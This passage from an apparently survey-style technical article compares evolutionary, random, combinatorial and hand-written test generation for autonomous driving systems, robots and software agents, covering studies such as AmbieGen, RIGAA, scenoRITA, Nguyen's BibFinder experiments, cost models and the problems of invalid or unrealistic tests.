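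This is because random search here generated 5,090 roads, scored them all with the simplified car model, and sent only the best one to the simulator. AmbieGen used about the same number of evaluations to produce a batch of around seven, so random search used much more computing time for each road it delivered. Plain random testing, which simulates every valid road without scoring it first, would have run many more tests, although each would probably have been easier. The experiment did not include that baseline, so the 14 to 8 result shows that evolution makes better use of the simplified model than random search does, but not that two hours of AmbieGen beat two hours of plain random testing.

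The robot was a simulated four-wheeled Pioneer that plans a route and then steers round obstacles using its laser. AmbieGen found an average of 9 failures and random search found 2. Humeniuk and colleagues do not say how many rooms each method delivered, so this gap may have the same cause. Adding diversity as a second objective made the rooms vary much more but shortened the routes. The search reached routes of about 278 metres when it maximised only route length, and 252 metres with both objectives. Random search reached 159 metres.

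The team tested the third agent, a thermostat, only in the simplified model, which they had fitted to measurements from a real room. Each test is a day's heating schedule, and the requirement allows a typical error of one degree. The worst schedules from random search produced an error of 1.6 degrees and those from AmbieGen about 3, so both methods found violations. Some of these tests may be unfair, because a schedule can include a drop of four degrees from one period to the next. The thermostat can only switch a heater on and off, so it cannot cool the room faster than the room loses heat with the heater off.

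### Starting from better roads

An evolutionary search with a small budget can waste much of it on a poor first population. Humeniuk, Khomh and Antoniol (2023), in *Reinforcement learning informed evolutionary search for autonomous systems testing*, addressed this with RIGAA, which first trains a second agent to design tests. This second agent is rewarded according to a quick estimate of how hard the test is, plus a bonus for using new elements. It then generates 40% of the first population, the rest is generated randomly, and the search runs as usual.

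Starting scenarios affected the results considerably. In two-hour runs on the BeamNG driver, RIGAA found an average of 25.7 failures, AmbieGen 20.6 and Frenetic 14.0. RIGAA and AmbieGen used the same algorithm here and differed only in their starting populations, so RIGAA's better starting population accounts for its 25% advantage (p = 0.022). When two driving-test tools start from different scenarios, the difference in their results may therefore be due to the scenarios as much as the tools.

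The two hours do not include the designer's training, which took about seven hours for roads. At its average rate, AmbieGen would find about 72 failures in seven hours. RIGAA finds about five more failures per run than AmbieGen, so it would need around 14 runs to make up for the training. Since the designer can be reused, training it could be worthwhile for a team that tests every new version of a controller, but not for one that runs a single test campaign.

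In this experiment, AmbieGen scored its roads with the full simulator and found 20.6 failures. In the 2022 experiment, a search that used the full simulator did significantly worse than AmbieGen with the simplified model, which found 14. The earlier search had a population of 25 and produced four new roads per generation, while the later one had a population of 50 and produced ten. These settings may explain why the full simulator did better in the later experiment, but either way, the claim that a simplified model finds more failures per hour is less certain than it seemed in 2022.

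Random testing's one advantage was that its roads were more varied. Two of its roads differed by 0.95 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.75 for RIGAA. The failures that RIGAA, AmbieGen and Frenetic found did not differ significantly in variety. Random testing also made the car fail, with 92% of the car's area leaving the lane on the worst road of an average run, above the 85% threshold. A developer who needs only one failing road for this driver could find it without evolutionary search.

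### Evolving all of the traffic

Huai and colleagues ran 79,051 tests of Apollo on maps of four places in California. The smallest map, of a city block, has 60 lanes, and the largest, of Sunnyvale, has 3,061. Apollo received the true positions of all other road users, and the simulated car followed Apollo's planned path exactly, so the failures come from planning rather than from the cameras or the steering.

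scenoRITA found 1,146 unique violations. Its two rivals, AV-Fuzzer and AutoFuzz, also breed or mutate traffic, but one found 7 and the other 37. To remove duplicates, scenoRITA groups violations by features such as the car's speed and, for collisions, the type and size of the other party and the side of the impact. The place is also one of the features, so the same planning mistake at two distant junctions may count as two violations.

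Several differences between the tools contribute to this enormous gap:

- scenoRITA generated about five to eight times as many scenarios in the same time. This alone would reduce its lead over the better rival from 31-fold to somewhere between four- and sixfold.
- It searches for speeding, slow lane changes and uncomfortable driving as well as collisions. AV-Fuzzer looks only for collisions, and AutoFuzz for collisions and cars that leave the road.
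- It can place traffic anywhere on a map. The rivals work from one or two types of scenario that people have to set up in advance, such as a left turn at a particular junction.

The last of these matters most for the comparison with hand-written tests. AutoFuzz needs 10 values for every type of scenario and another 20 for each road user in it, so a junction with one other car and one pedestrian requires 50. To specify a single position, a developer must open the map in a special viewer, choose a point, look up its coordinates and work out which way the vehicle should face. scenoRITA derives all this from the map. Its result is good evidence that a search confined to a few hand-made templates misses most of what can go wrong elsewhere. It is weaker evidence for evolutionary search, because the totals do not separate the effect of evolution from that of the wider choice of scenarios. The right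 comparison would be with a random generator that uses scenoRITA's encoding and oracles.

### Covering combinations without a search

Combinatorial testing is another alternative to evolutionary search, besides random testing. It generates tests automatically without a fitness function. The tester lists a few values for each setting and picks a strength t. A program then builds a set of tests in which every combination of values for any t settings occurs at least once.

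Testing every combination of 20 scenario settings with five values each would take about 95 trillion runs. A strength-3 suite instead covers every combination of values for each set of three settings. Any three settings have 5 × 5 × 5 = 125 combinations, so the suite needs at least 125 tests and in practice somewhat more. Random testing would need about 1,850 tests to have a 95% chance of covering all the same combinations.

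In *An empirical comparison of combinatorial testing and search-based testing*, Klück, Li and colleagues (2023) compared this method with a genetic algorithm and random testing on two prototypes of an automatic braking system. To make the comparison fair, they used the same description of possible scenarios for all three methods and kept the test suites similar in size. They based the description on three types of car-to-car test and four types of pedestrian test from Euro NCAP's protocols, and extended it to include up to three other vehicles and two pedestrians.

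Combinatorial testing at strength 3 found every type of fault on the researchers' list and covered the most combinations. The genetic algorithm and random testing did not find every type in every experiment, although all three methods could make the braking systems fail. Klück and colleagues call combinatorial and search-based testing complementary.

Combinatorial testing thus found more kinds of failure than evolutionary search with about the same number of tests, even though it used no feedback from the simulator. This fits the earlier evidence that searches concentrate on a few clusters. But a combinatorial suite of strength 3 can miss a failure that requires four particular values at once. Studies of servers and databases found that strengths of 4 to 6 were enough to reveal all faults, but Klück and colleagues point out that nobody has established the limit for driving systems. A combinatorial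 suite can also miss a failure at 42 km/h if its list of speeds contains only 40 and 45, whereas a genetic algorithm that treats speed as continuous can move toward it.

The two methods also combine well. Ben Abdessalem and colleagues had already used combinatorial testing at strength 2 to choose the weather and roads for their first population, so the search started from a broad sample instead of depending on luck.

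The study used Euro NCAP's fixed tests as source material for generating scenarios but did not include them in the comparison. It therefore shows what a generator can do with a hand-written protocol, but not how many of the faults the protocol would have exposed by itself.

### Competitions between tools

Researchers usually install and configure the rival tools they compare with their own, which gives their own tool an advantage. A yearly competition reduces this advantage by running all entries in the same way. It began as part of a workshop on search-based software testing (SBST), which later added fuzzing to its name and became SBFT.

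In the 2021 driving competition, each entry was a program that generated roads for the BeamNG driver. The organisers' software checked whether a road was valid, ran the car on it and returned the result before the tool could submit another. A tool could therefore learn from earlier runs, but a long road used up more of its time. The comparison covered the number of failures, their variety and the share of valid roads. Every road was flat, with two lanes, sunny weather and no other traffic. According to Humeniuk and colleagues, the driver also knows the shape of the whole road in advance, so the tests measure how it handles bends at speed rather than how well it sees.

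Evolutionary tools won in 2021 (Frenetic) and 2022 (AmbieGen). In 2023, however, CRAG led for both driving agents on feature-map coverage, which is measured on a grid of features similar to DeepHyperion's. CRAG uses combinatorial testing to choose what kinds of road to build, so its lead agrees with Klück and colleagues' finding that combinatorial testing covers the most. Evolutionary tools can win when tools are ranked by the failures they find, but they don't generally lead when coverage is also counted.

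The rules can also favour a tool that is trained in advance. RIGAA took seven hours to train, and a competition that starts the clock when the first road is due would not count that time. The ranking compares generators only with each other, not with a hand-written suite.

### Comparing two versions of a system

CoCoMagic (2025) evolves scenarios in which two versions of a driving system behave differently. Like metamorphic testing, it helps when nobody can state the right outcome in advance. If the old version waits behind a cyclist and the new version overtakes, a developer can see that the update changed the car's behaviour, without having written a rule for how long to wait.

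A person still has to judge any difference between the versions, because the new one may be better. Like MADRID's regret score, the comparison cannot reveal a mistake that both versions share. The approach is therefore most useful for checking an update to a system that already works reasonably well. Finding faults that persist across versions still requires an ordinary oracle or a hand-written scenario with a known correct outcome.

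## Evolved tests compared with hand-written suites in coverage and cost

Only two studies of agents or vehicle controllers appear to have compared evolved tests with hand-written ones. Both are from 2008, and neither tested a trained policy. Two other studies compare manual tests with tests generated without evolution, and one of these has the most detailed cost figures.

### Parking and braking systems

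In *Automatic Testing of an Autonomous Parking System Using Evolutionary Computation*, Bühler and Wegener (2004) evolved scenarios for an autonomous parking system and scored each one by the quality of the parking manoeuvre. They tried two fitness functions, one based on a distance and one on an area, and the search converged faster with the area. Wegener and Bühler report the same result in *Evaluation of Different Fitness Functions for the Evolutionary Testing*. The area probably worked better because it can reflect the whole manoeuvre, while a smallest distance depends on a single moment, so more of the small changes to a scenario affect the area score. The quartiles in Nguyen's formula have a similar effect.

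*Evolutionary functional testing* (Bühler and Wegener, 2008) presented two automotive case studies and, for one of them, compared evolved tests with manual and random ones. Premium cars by then contained 50 to 70 software-based systems from various suppliers, and Bühler and Wegener wanted to automate functional tests of those systems. Nguyen and colleagues later cited this work on parking and brake assistants as showing that evolved tests do better than both random and manual ones.

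That citation only weakly supports a general claim, because the comparison covers one application and the abstract gives no figures for it. Any such comparison depends on how many tests people wrote, how well they knew the system, and whether the search had hours of simulator time that the manual suite did not need.

### What each method found in BibFinder

Nguyen's thesis contains the other comparison and lists the bugs individually, which shows what each method missed. The comparison uses BibFinder, the bibliography program, whose three agents collect references from a computer and the web, store them in a database and exchange them with other copies of the program. Each test is a sequence of messages to these agents.

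Nguyen derived the manual tests from the goals in BibFinder's design. For the goal of updating the database, one test sends a well-formed reference and checks for the reply "Update OK", and another sends a malformed one and checks for "Update NOT OK". Nguyen wrote 12 tests for six goals, then added three more so that the suite executed every statement in the program's main packages.

The random tests combined standard message protocols with random data, and a monitoring program checked for crashes. The evolutionary search started from the manual tests and used 178 mutants, which are copies of the program with one small deliberate error each. A test scored well if it made mutants behave differently from the original. Three doctoral students also planted 15 realistic bugs, each in its own copy of BibFinder. Nguyen ran every method ten times.

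| Tests | Real bugs found | Planted bugs found | Time to the last bug |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 manual tests from goals | 4 | not tried separately | 8 seconds |
| The same 12 plus 3 for coverage | 5 | 10 of 15 | 10 seconds |
| Random tests | 2 | 3 of 15 | 1.6 minutes |
| Tests evolved from the manual ones | 6 | none of the 4 left over | 70 minutes |

Together, the methods found seven real bugs and 11 planted ones. The 15 manual tests found 15 of these 18 bugs in about ten seconds of computing time, although the thesis does not count the hours it took to write them. Evolution added one real bug to the five that its starting tests exposed. This bug made BibFinder crash when asked to add a certain kind of incorrect reference. The search found it in the 18th generation by changing a message and filling it with data from the database.

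The search also missed a real bug that random testing found, a crash while reading a reference. Only random testing exposed a planted infinite loop, but Nguyen did not run the search on the copy of the program that contained it. Nguyen plots the progress of both methods by cycle, which makes the comparison uneven because 18 cycles took 70 minutes for the search but less than two minutes for random testing. In 70 minutes, random testing could have completed about 700 cycles. Unless random testing was given that much time, the bug that only the search found is weak evidence for evolutionary search.

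The methods also used different oracles. Each manual test came with an expected reply, while the random tests mainly caught crashes. Random testing found five bugs, all of them fatal. The manual suite found all nine moderate bugs, such as a missing reply or field, and random testing found none of them. Some of the manual suite's advantage therefore came from having expected replies to check against, and random messages with the same expected replies might have done better.

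None of the methods found the last four planted bugs, which were in the part of BibFinder that searches folders on the computer. A test could reveal them only by changing the files in those folders. Nguyen had written no tests for this feature because it was unfinished, and the random and evolved tests could change only messages. Hawkins and Alexander expected a generator to share fewer of the programmers' mistakes than a manual suite does, but it can do so only if its encoding covers parts of the system that the manual suite leaves out.

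### More messages than people would write

Nguyen also compared manual tests with tests generated from an ontology, here a formal description of the messages agents can exchange, the fields in each message, and the values those fields may take. The generator fills in templates with valid values and deliberately invalid ones, such as a negative price for a book, but does not evolve the tests.

In a small book-trading program, 434 generated tests and 12 manual tests covered the same types of content and revealed the same faults. The generated tests did better on a newer version of BibFinder, whose ontology has 27 classes, one of them with 42 properties. In an hour, the generator produced about 1,270 tests that covered all 27 classes and revealed six faults, while the 14 manual tests covered 13 classes and revealed four.

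The manual tests exposed one fault for every 3.5 tests, compared with about one for every 210 generated tests. This difference hardly matters when a test takes a few seconds. If each test needed a minute in a driving simulator, the generated tests would take about 21 hours and the manual ones about 15 minutes. Writing another 14 manual tests, one for each class left out, might also have closed much of the gap.

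Ordinary software is only an analogy, because its tests call functions instead of placing an agent in a world. In 2014, Kracht, Petrovic and Walcott-Justice, in *Empirically Evaluating the Quality of Automatically Generated and Manually Written Test Suites*, compared developers' tests for ten open-source Java programs with tests generated by EvoSuite, an evolutionary tool. The developers' tests executed 31.5% of the branches in the code and EvoSuite's executed 31.9%. The developers' tests detected 42.1% of mutants, which are copies of a program with small deliberate faults, and EvoSuite's detected 39.9%. Kracht and colleagues chose these programs partly because earlier work had used them to tune EvoSuite, which probably improved its results. The developers' tests also missed about two-thirds of the branches, so they were easier to match than the tests experts write for a safety-critical controller.

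### Where people's time goes

The most detailed cost figures come from *Evaluating System-Level Test Generation for Industrial Software* (Zafar, Afzal and Enoiu, 2022), which measured the time needed to test the fire-detection part of a train control system made by Alstom in Sweden. Alstom's testers had written one suite by hand. A combinatorial tool generated three more, at strengths 2, 3 and 4. The researchers used model-based testing for the last suite. They drew a diagram of the system's states, and a program generated tests by walking through it at random.

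The last column shows each suite's MC/DC coverage, a measure of how fully it exercised the code's logic. Among other things, MC/DC requires tests showing that each condition in a decision can change the outcome on its own.

| Suite | Tests | People's time | Time to run | MC/DC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manual | 17 | 7.7 hours | 5 minutes | 79% |
| Model-based | 150 | 5.9 hours | 10 minutes | 88% |
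| Combinatorial, strength 4 | 50 | 4.5 hours | 7 minutes | 80% |
| Combinatorial, strength 3 | 22 | 3.5 hours | 6 minutes | 76% |
| Combinatorial, strength 2 | 10 | 2.7 hours | 4 minutes | 59% |

The model-based figure includes half an hour for checking the diagram, which the published total leaves out. People's time here also includes the few seconds the tools took to generate the tests. People spent most of the remaining time building the model or turning combinations into scripts with expected results.

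A hand-written test took about 27 minutes on average, so preparing the model took as long as writing 13 tests by hand. An evolutionary search also takes time to prepare, so it makes little sense for a suite of ten scenarios unless it is likely to find failures those ten would miss.

Zafar and colleagues did not count the faults each suite revealed, so the 88% does not show that the model-based tests find faults better. They cite an earlier study of the same kind of train software in which generated tests matched manual ones on a simpler coverage measure but detected fewer planted errors. Their cost figures also leave out tool development and maintenance. They argue that these costs matter less over time, which is reasonable for a tool that many projects share but less so for an encoding built for one robot.

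### The cost of an evolutionary search

For a train controller that runs a whole suite in minutes, computing time is negligible. It is a larger part of the cost for an agent in a simulator. Nguyen and colleagues' 2012 search for the cleaning agent had a limit of 30 × 100 tests. With five runs per test and 45 seconds per run, a search that reached the limit would take:

30 × 100 × 5 × 45 s = 675,000 s = 187.5 hours

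Five machines in parallel would finish in 37.5 hours. Nguyen's thesis gives 40 to 60 seconds per run, so the total could range from 167 to 250 simulator hours. Fifty hand-written rooms, also with five runs each, would take just over three hours.

The search therefore uses about 60 times as much computing time, but at an assumed 20 cents per machine-hour, 187.5 hours cost only $37.50, probably less than an hour of an engineer's time. A driving simulator that renders camera images needs more expensive hardware, and a test on a physical robot needs someone to supervise it.

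People's time is harder to compare because the two methods require it at different stages. In a simple model, the hours that people spend on each over v versions of an agent are:

- Hand-written suite: n · w + v · n · m
- Evolutionary search: s + v · g · r

For the hand-written suite, n is the number of scenarios, w is the time to write one, and m is the time to update one for a new version. For the search, s is the setup time, g is the number of failures a person must examine for each version, and r is the time each failure takes.

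This example uses Alstom's figure of 27 minutes for w, the time to write one scenario, and invented values for everything else. A suite of 100 scenarios takes 45 hours to write and, at three minutes per scenario, five hours to update for each version. Suppose the search takes 40 hours to set up, and each version produces 20 failures that need 15 minutes each, which also adds five hours per version. The totals for the two methods then differ by only five hours, however many versions there are.

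This balance can easily change. If the search reports 400 failures without grouping similar ones, examining them takes 100 hours per version. But if a new simulator forces developers to rewrite every scenario, the hand-written suite takes another 45 hours for that version. The new simulator will probably also require changes to the search's encoding, but developers would have only one encoding to update, compared with 100 scenarios.

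Examining the failures may well be the largest cost in practice. In one run of Sorokin and colleagues' parking test, NSGA-II found 429 failures. An engineer who spent 15 minutes on each would need 107 hours, or almost three working weeks. Grouping failures reduces this work, but somebody still has to check that the failures in a group have the same cause.

*Transferring Interactive Search-Based Software Testing to Industry* (2018) reports the same difficulty at a company where researchers introduced a search that users can guide. They concluded that the search could evolve useful tests in that setting but needed better ways of communicating them to users. Engineers save little time with a good test if they cannot tell why the search selected it.

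Realism also adds to the cost. According to *Acquire Driving Scenarios Efficiently* (2023), generated driving scenarios are cheaper than those extracted from recordings of real traffic, but most have no direct link to real traffic, so their realism is unproven. The paper proposes choosing between the two, or combining them, based on the cost of reaching a given coverage of a predefined scenario space. It also accounts for the error of the model that generates the scenarios. The cost of reaching a given coverage is a better basis for a budget than the number of tests, although a low cost per covered situation does not guarantee a low cost per fault.

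### What a fixed suite does better

Manufacturers keep hand-written suites mainly for reasons other than cost. In *An Efficient Strategy for Testing ADAS on HiL Test Systems*, Steinhauser, Boncler and colleagues from a Karlsruhe research centre and Porsche describe requirement-based testing, with at least one test for each requirement, as the prevailing approach in the car industry. They also see this approach coming under strain as cars gain more assistance systems that must work in more conditions.

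Besides helping to diagnose failures, the link from requirement to test lets developers see which tests to revise when a requirement changes, and lets an outside assessor check the list for anything missing. A claim that a search ran for 37 hours and found nothing is much harder to assess, because the assessor would have to judge the encoding, the fitness function and the search algorithm.

Safety standards reinforce this practice. Alstom's testers follow two European railway standards, EN 50128 and EN 50657. According to Zafar and colleagues, these require a test suite to execute the code for every requirement. For road vehicles, ISO 26262 recommends suites that achieve full MC/DC. A hand-written suite derived from the requirements fits the railway rule, but the one in the Alstom study fell well short of full MC/DC.

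However, tests can be traced to requirements even if people do not write every one. The model-based suite and two of the three combinatorial suites also covered all of the fire-detection requirements, while the combinatorial suite at strength 2 covered 66%. Evolved tests can also be linked to a requirement through the fitness function. If it measures how far the battery falls towards the required minimum of 10%, every failure the search finds relates to that requirement. When the search finds no failure, a manual suite has an advantage because it can still provide specific situations in which the agent met the requirement.

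A fixed suite is also better for measuring progress. If version 1 of an agent passes 41 of 50 scenarios and version 2 passes 46 of the same 50, the developer can see which results changed and, with the seeds fixed, replay them. Separate evolutionary searches produce different tests. If they find 12 failures in version 1 and nine in version 2, the agent may have improved, or the second search may have missed more failures by chance. The developer would need to search both versions repeatedly to tell.

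Evolved tests are especially misleading for comparing agents. Suppose robots A and B each fail in 2% of rooms, and their failures are unrelated. If a search finds 100 rooms where A fails, B will fail in about two of them. B then appears far better, although the two are equally reliable. Searching for B's failures instead would reverse the ranking. Euro NCAP's fixed protocols avoid this problem, though manufacturers can tune their cars to them.

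A tester can compare agents fairly on difficult cases without writing the cases by hand. *No Regrets* (Rutherford et al., 2024) evaluates each trained agent on the levels where it does worst in a large random sample. For cleaning robots, a tester could draw 10,000 random rooms, run every robot in all of them, and average each robot's success rate over the 100 rooms where it did worst. The comparison is fair because every robot faces the same 10,000 rooms, and no search has adapted them to one robot.

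The tester should run each robot again in its worst 100 rooms, since some will be there only because of bad luck in the first runs. The sample will contain few examples of any failure that occurs in fewer than one room in 10,000. With five runs of 45 seconds each, the first round alone takes 625 simulator hours per robot, more than three times the evolutionary search's limit. This approach is better suited to the fast, simple environments in which researchers train policies than to a full driving simulator.

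### Old tests for a new version

Repeating the same tests is useful only while they still test what they were meant to. *Did We Test All Scenarios for Automated and Autonomous Driving Systems?* (Hauer, Schmidt and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a lane change on a two-lane highway. A car has to move into a gap between two others, and the test checks whether it keeps a safe distance from them. One version of the driving system comes too close to another car, so the test exposes a fault. A second version keeps larger distances, so it finds the gap too small and passes the test by staying in its lane.

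The second car might still change lanes dangerously when the gap is a few metres longer, and the old test will never reveal this. Hauer and colleagues conclude that developers need new tests for each version of a system. Their example uses recorded drives as tests, but the argument applies to any scenario with fixed positions and speeds, whether written by hand or evolved. The problem is probably worse for evolved tests, because the search fits them closely to one version's weaknesses.

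A developer can reduce this problem by adding a check to each test that the agent attempted the manoeuvre in question. If the car stays in its lane, the result is then "not tested" instead of a pass. Human authors can write this check easily because they know the purpose of the test. For an evolved test, someone first has to work out what made the scenario difficult.

Evolved failures can still be useful as regression tests, which developers repeat after each change to see whether an old fault has returned. *Unsupervised testing of autonomy software* (Hickey and Vlahopoulos, 2026) used a genetic algorithm to interfere with the GPS data of a simulated military vehicle following another in a convoy. The algorithm varied the start, length and size of the interference to find severe and varied failures, such as losing contact with the leader or drifting off the path. The output is a set of cases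 that engineers can replay.

In the last generation, a GPS error that started at 1.1 metres and grew by 0.1 metres per second, reaching about four metres after half a minute, was enough to make the vehicle fail. An engineer writing the test by hand might have tried 20 metres, which could confirm that the vehicle fails but not how little interference it takes. If the next version copes with the 1.1-metre case, it may still fail at 1.5 metres. The developers should keep the old case to check their repair and run the search again to find the new limit.

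Hickey and Vlahopoulos argue that scripted scenarios may miss rare failures that require a precise combination of inputs. Their argument remains untested because they compared the search only with random interference, which exposed far fewer failure-causing conditions.

### Reducing a suite

Keeping every failure from every search would soon produce a suite too large to manage, but developers can safely remove tests that duplicate others. In the Alstom study, Zafar and colleagues cut 150 model-based tests to 39 by removing those that differed from another test only in inputs that had no effect on the system's decision.

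Removing tests that only seem unnecessary is riskier. The model-based suite had nine tests with no equivalent in any other suite. When the researchers discarded these, the suite still covered every requirement, but its MC/DC fell from 88% to 84%. A developer who removed tests based only on requirement coverage would not have noticed the loss. Four of the 17 manual tests also had no equivalent in the much larger model-based suite.

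A developer testing an agent in a simulator could group its failures by behaviour and keep a few from each group. Keeping only the worst failure in each group saves the most time but depends heavily on how well the grouping separates different faults. If two faults make a car leave the road in the same way, the suite may keep a test for only one of them, and it would then pass once that fault was repaired, even though the other remained.

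### Who should choose the scenarios

Hauer and colleagues propose designing tests in two steps. First, people, or a program that groups recorded drives, list scenario types, such as a lane change or emergency braking. A program then generates specific tests of each type for the current version of the system. The researchers describe evolutionary and other searches as a popular way to generate these tests, because failures are more likely in extreme cases.

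They also offer a statistical test of whether the list is complete. Assume that one type is missing from the list and makes up a share p of real traffic scenarios. The test computes how many scenarios developers must record to have a given chance, for example 95%, of seeing every type at least once, including the missing one. If they have recorded more than that and found no new type, they can stop looking for types at least that common.

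For p = 0.1%, three of the four example lists required about 3,000 recorded scenarios, consistent with the 3/p rule for random testing. The fourth required about 46,000, because some of the types already on that list make up only 0.01% of traffic. These figures hold only if the recordings represent the places and conditions in which the car will drive, so recordings from a single stretch of motorway would not be suitable.

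The test can support a claim that a hand-written list includes all but the rarest types of scenario, but it does not show whether developers have tested each type sufficiently. A type such as "lane change" contains endless combinations of gaps and speeds, and a few hand-written examples can easily miss the ones in which the car fails. Evolutionary search is most useful within a type that people have already named and linked to a requirement. It is less suited to discovering new types, because its tests cannot include a road user that the encoding leaves out.

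## How automatic test generation goes wrong

An evolutionary search keeps any test that scores well, whatever the reason. If a test room scores well because no robot could cross it, or because the simulator has a bug, the search uses that room as a parent and soon produces many more like it. The tester then gets a long list of failures, some of which the agent did not cause.

### Tests that no agent could pass

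Suppose a random generator walls off the charging station in one room in a hundred, so that every robot runs out of power there. A tester who generates 100 random rooms will find about one like this and can delete it. A search that rewards battery drain will give that room a very high score, and after a few dozen generations most rooms in the population may have unreachable chargers. The underground flight paths of 1994 and the boxed-in robots that Nguyen's formula excluded are earlier examples of this drift toward impossible tests.

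*When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs* (Riccio and Tonella, 2022) measured how many generated tests are invalid. The tests were images for neural network classifiers, not environments for agents, but the study is valuable because 220 people checked the results. Five tools generated images that a network misclassified. The images were based on handwritten digits, photographs of house numbers, or ImageNet, a large collection of photographs of everyday things. Two people looked at each image, and each either said what it showed or rejected it as not belonging to the collection it was based on. The study left out images that only one of them rejected.

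On average, people accepted 96% of the generated handwritten digits and 81% of the house numbers as valid, but the rates varied widely between tools. DeepJanus, which uses NSGA-II, changes the outline of a digit rather than its pixels. All of its handwritten digits were valid, but only 61% of its house numbers were, probably because it turned colour photographs into black and white outlines. An encoding that keeps tests valid in one environment may produce invalid ones in another.

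For rooms and roads, developers can usually write validity constraints, such as a rule that furniture must not overlap. When a new test breaks a constraint, the tool can discard the test, repair it or give it the worst score. AsFault, a road generator that Humeniuk and colleagues describe, repeats the same crossover or mutation and becomes more likely to give up with each failed attempt.

Nobody can write such a list of rules for photographs, but testers can use an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses an image and rebuilds it. An autoencoder trained on real images rebuilds similar images accurately and strange ones badly, so testers can reject any image with a large reconstruction error. Riccio and Tonella tried two validators of this kind, which matched human judgments 78% of the time.

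The validators rejected some valid images and accepted some invalid ones. People accepted 81% of the handwritten digits produced by DeepXplore, a tool that adds patches and lighting effects, but both validators accepted only 35%. On ImageNet, the validators accepted all 20 images from another tool, Sinvad. People agreed with each other about only ten of these, and rejected four of the ten. Riccio and Tonella suggest that the validators' autoencoders had learned so many small details from ImageNet that they could rebuild almost any picture, including meaningless ones.

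A scenario can satisfy every constraint and still be impossible, so a tester also needs a solvability check. For the cleaning robot, a route planner that knows the whole map can check that a wide enough path leads to all the waste and to the charger, and that the battery will last. For a car, a reference driver can try the road first. Biagiola and colleagues collected training data with a suitable driver, an autopilot that knows the exact shape of the road and the car's position. It completed 25 random roads in both directions in all three of their simulators. If such a driver can complete an evolved road, the road is drivable, but an agent that sees only a camera image might still have no fair chance, for example if a sharp bend lies just behind a hill.

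Testers also disagree about which tests are unfair. Song, Bensoussan and Mousavi, in *Synthetic vs. Real*, mention a study that removed scenarios in which a collision was unavoidable from the start, but they think such scenarios can still be relevant. Suppose a pedestrian steps out from behind a parked van, five metres in front of a car travelling at 50 km/h. Even if the car brakes instantly at 8 m/s², it needs about 12 metres to stop and will hit the pedestrian at about 38 km/h. If it doesn't brake, it will hit the pedestrian at 50 km/h. A pass-or-fail oracle gives both outcomes the same result, while a score based on impact speed separates them. If the simulation started ten seconds earlier, a careful driver might have slowed down beside the van.

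### Crashes unlike those on the road

A valid, solvable test can still look nothing like what the agent will meet in use. To check for this problem, Song and colleagues compared 1,049 simulated collisions from DeepScenario with 282 reports of real collisions that companies testing self-driving cars had filed with California's Department of Motor Vehicles. DeepScenario is a public collection of 33,530 scenarios for the Apollo driving system on a map of San Francisco. Its makers generated the scenarios by random choice, greedy search and reinforcement learning, not with a genetic algorithm. Song and colleagues started with 603 reports and left out 67 older ones that were hard to read and 254 in which a person was driving.

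They compared five attributes. The table shows the most telling values of each.

| Attribute | Value | Reported collisions | DeepScenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weather | Rain | 5.0% | 49.2% |
| Lighting | Daylight | 62.8% | 50.4% |
| Road surface | Wet | 6.0% | 49.2% |
| Road condition | Nothing unusual | 96.8% | 100% |
| Collision type | Rear end | 63.5% | 41.4% |
| Collision type | Side swipe | 17.4% | 34.6% |
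| Collision type | With a pedestrian | 0.4% | 10.1% |

The gap in rain comes from the design of DeepScenario, which used sunny and rainy weather equally often. More surprisingly, the collisions also split almost evenly, with 533 in sunshine and 516 in rain, and the split between day and night was even closer. Rain and darkness therefore seem to have made hardly any difference to the simulated car. Apollo may cope that well, or the simulator may have failed to reproduce how rain affects tyres or how darkness affects cameras. DeepScenario's first author confirmed in an interview with Song and colleagues that the simulator differs noticeably from reality, including in its weather.

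The real records have their own bias. San Francisco had rain or other precipitation on 18.6% of days in 2023, yet only 5% of the reported collisions happened in rain. The companies may have driven less in bad weather, and the reports don't show how much they drove in each condition.

Song and colleagues also measured how far each simulated collision was from its closest real counterpart. After removing repeats, they found 24 combinations of attributes in DeepScenario, 17 of which also occurred in the reports, and concluded that the simulated collisions are similar to real ones. This is weak evidence because the attributes are so coarse. In DeepScenario, the road condition never changes and the road surface depends on the weather, so only weather, lighting and collision type vary independently. Two kinds of weather, two kinds of lighting and six types of collision give 24 combinations, and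 DeepScenario contains all of them. The comparison leaves out speeds, positions and manoeuvres, which largely determine whether a crash is plausible. Song and colleagues recommend adding these.

They also recommend that generators use a wider range of realistic conditions and take their proportions from real critical scenarios. But copying the proportions too closely would defeat the purpose of the search. A set of 1,049 collisions that matched the California reports would include about four with pedestrians, none of them in rain. DeepScenario produced dozens of pedestrian collisions in rain, and a developer would want to know about them before the first real one. It therefore makes more sense to use realism to decide which failures to fix first than to delete every failure without a precedent.

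### Failures that belong to the simulator

Simulators have faults too. DeepScenario's first author told Song and colleagues that the SVL simulator could throw a vehicle into the air after a collision. A search that rewarded abrupt movement could easily end up producing scenarios that trigger this fault.

Failures can also become hard to check later. The company behind SVL stopped developing it in 2022, so Song and colleagues had to reconstruct the collisions from positions logged every half second. In 122 cases, the car and the other party were not touching at any logged moment. They may have touched between two logged moments or after the last one, but without the simulator nobody can replay the scene to check.

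Running the same test in a second simulator can help show whether a failure comes from the agent. Biagiola and colleagues call two simulators used this way digital siblings. They tested three neural networks that steer a car from camera images (Dave-2, Chauffeur and Epoch) in BeamNG, which models a car as masses joined by springs so its body can bend, and in Udacity's simulator, which treats the car as rigid. DeepHyperion evolved roads separately in each simulator, producing 10,260 tests in total. The team then ran each simulator's roads in the other one, sorted them into the same grid by turns and curvature, and multiplied the two simulators' failure probabilities in every cell, so a cell gets a high value only if the car often fails there in both.

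The researchers compared the results with those from a third simulator, a detailed copy of a one-sixteenth-scale electric car. They trained each network once on ordinary simulator images and once on images that another network had made to look like photographs. The table shows how strongly the failure probabilities in each of the other two simulators correlated with those in the detailed copy, where 1 is a perfect correlation.

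| Network and training images | BeamNG | Udacity | Both combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dave-2, simulated | 0.65 | 0.58 | 0.71 |
| Chauffeur, simulated | 0.73 | 0.59 | 0.70 |
| Epoch, simulated | 0.56 | 0.43 | 0.57 |
| Dave-2, photo-like | 0.39 | 0.38 | 0.46 |
| Chauffeur, photo-like | 0.42 | 0.34 | 0.42 |
| Epoch, photo-like | 0.47 | 0.52 | 0.45 |

The combination did best in four of the six cases, though in two its lead over BeamNG was tiny. Even a correlation of 0.71 explains only about half of the variation between cells, and 0.46 explains about a fifth. The lower half of the table may look worse partly because the networks trained on photo-like images failed less often, leaving fewer failures to predict.

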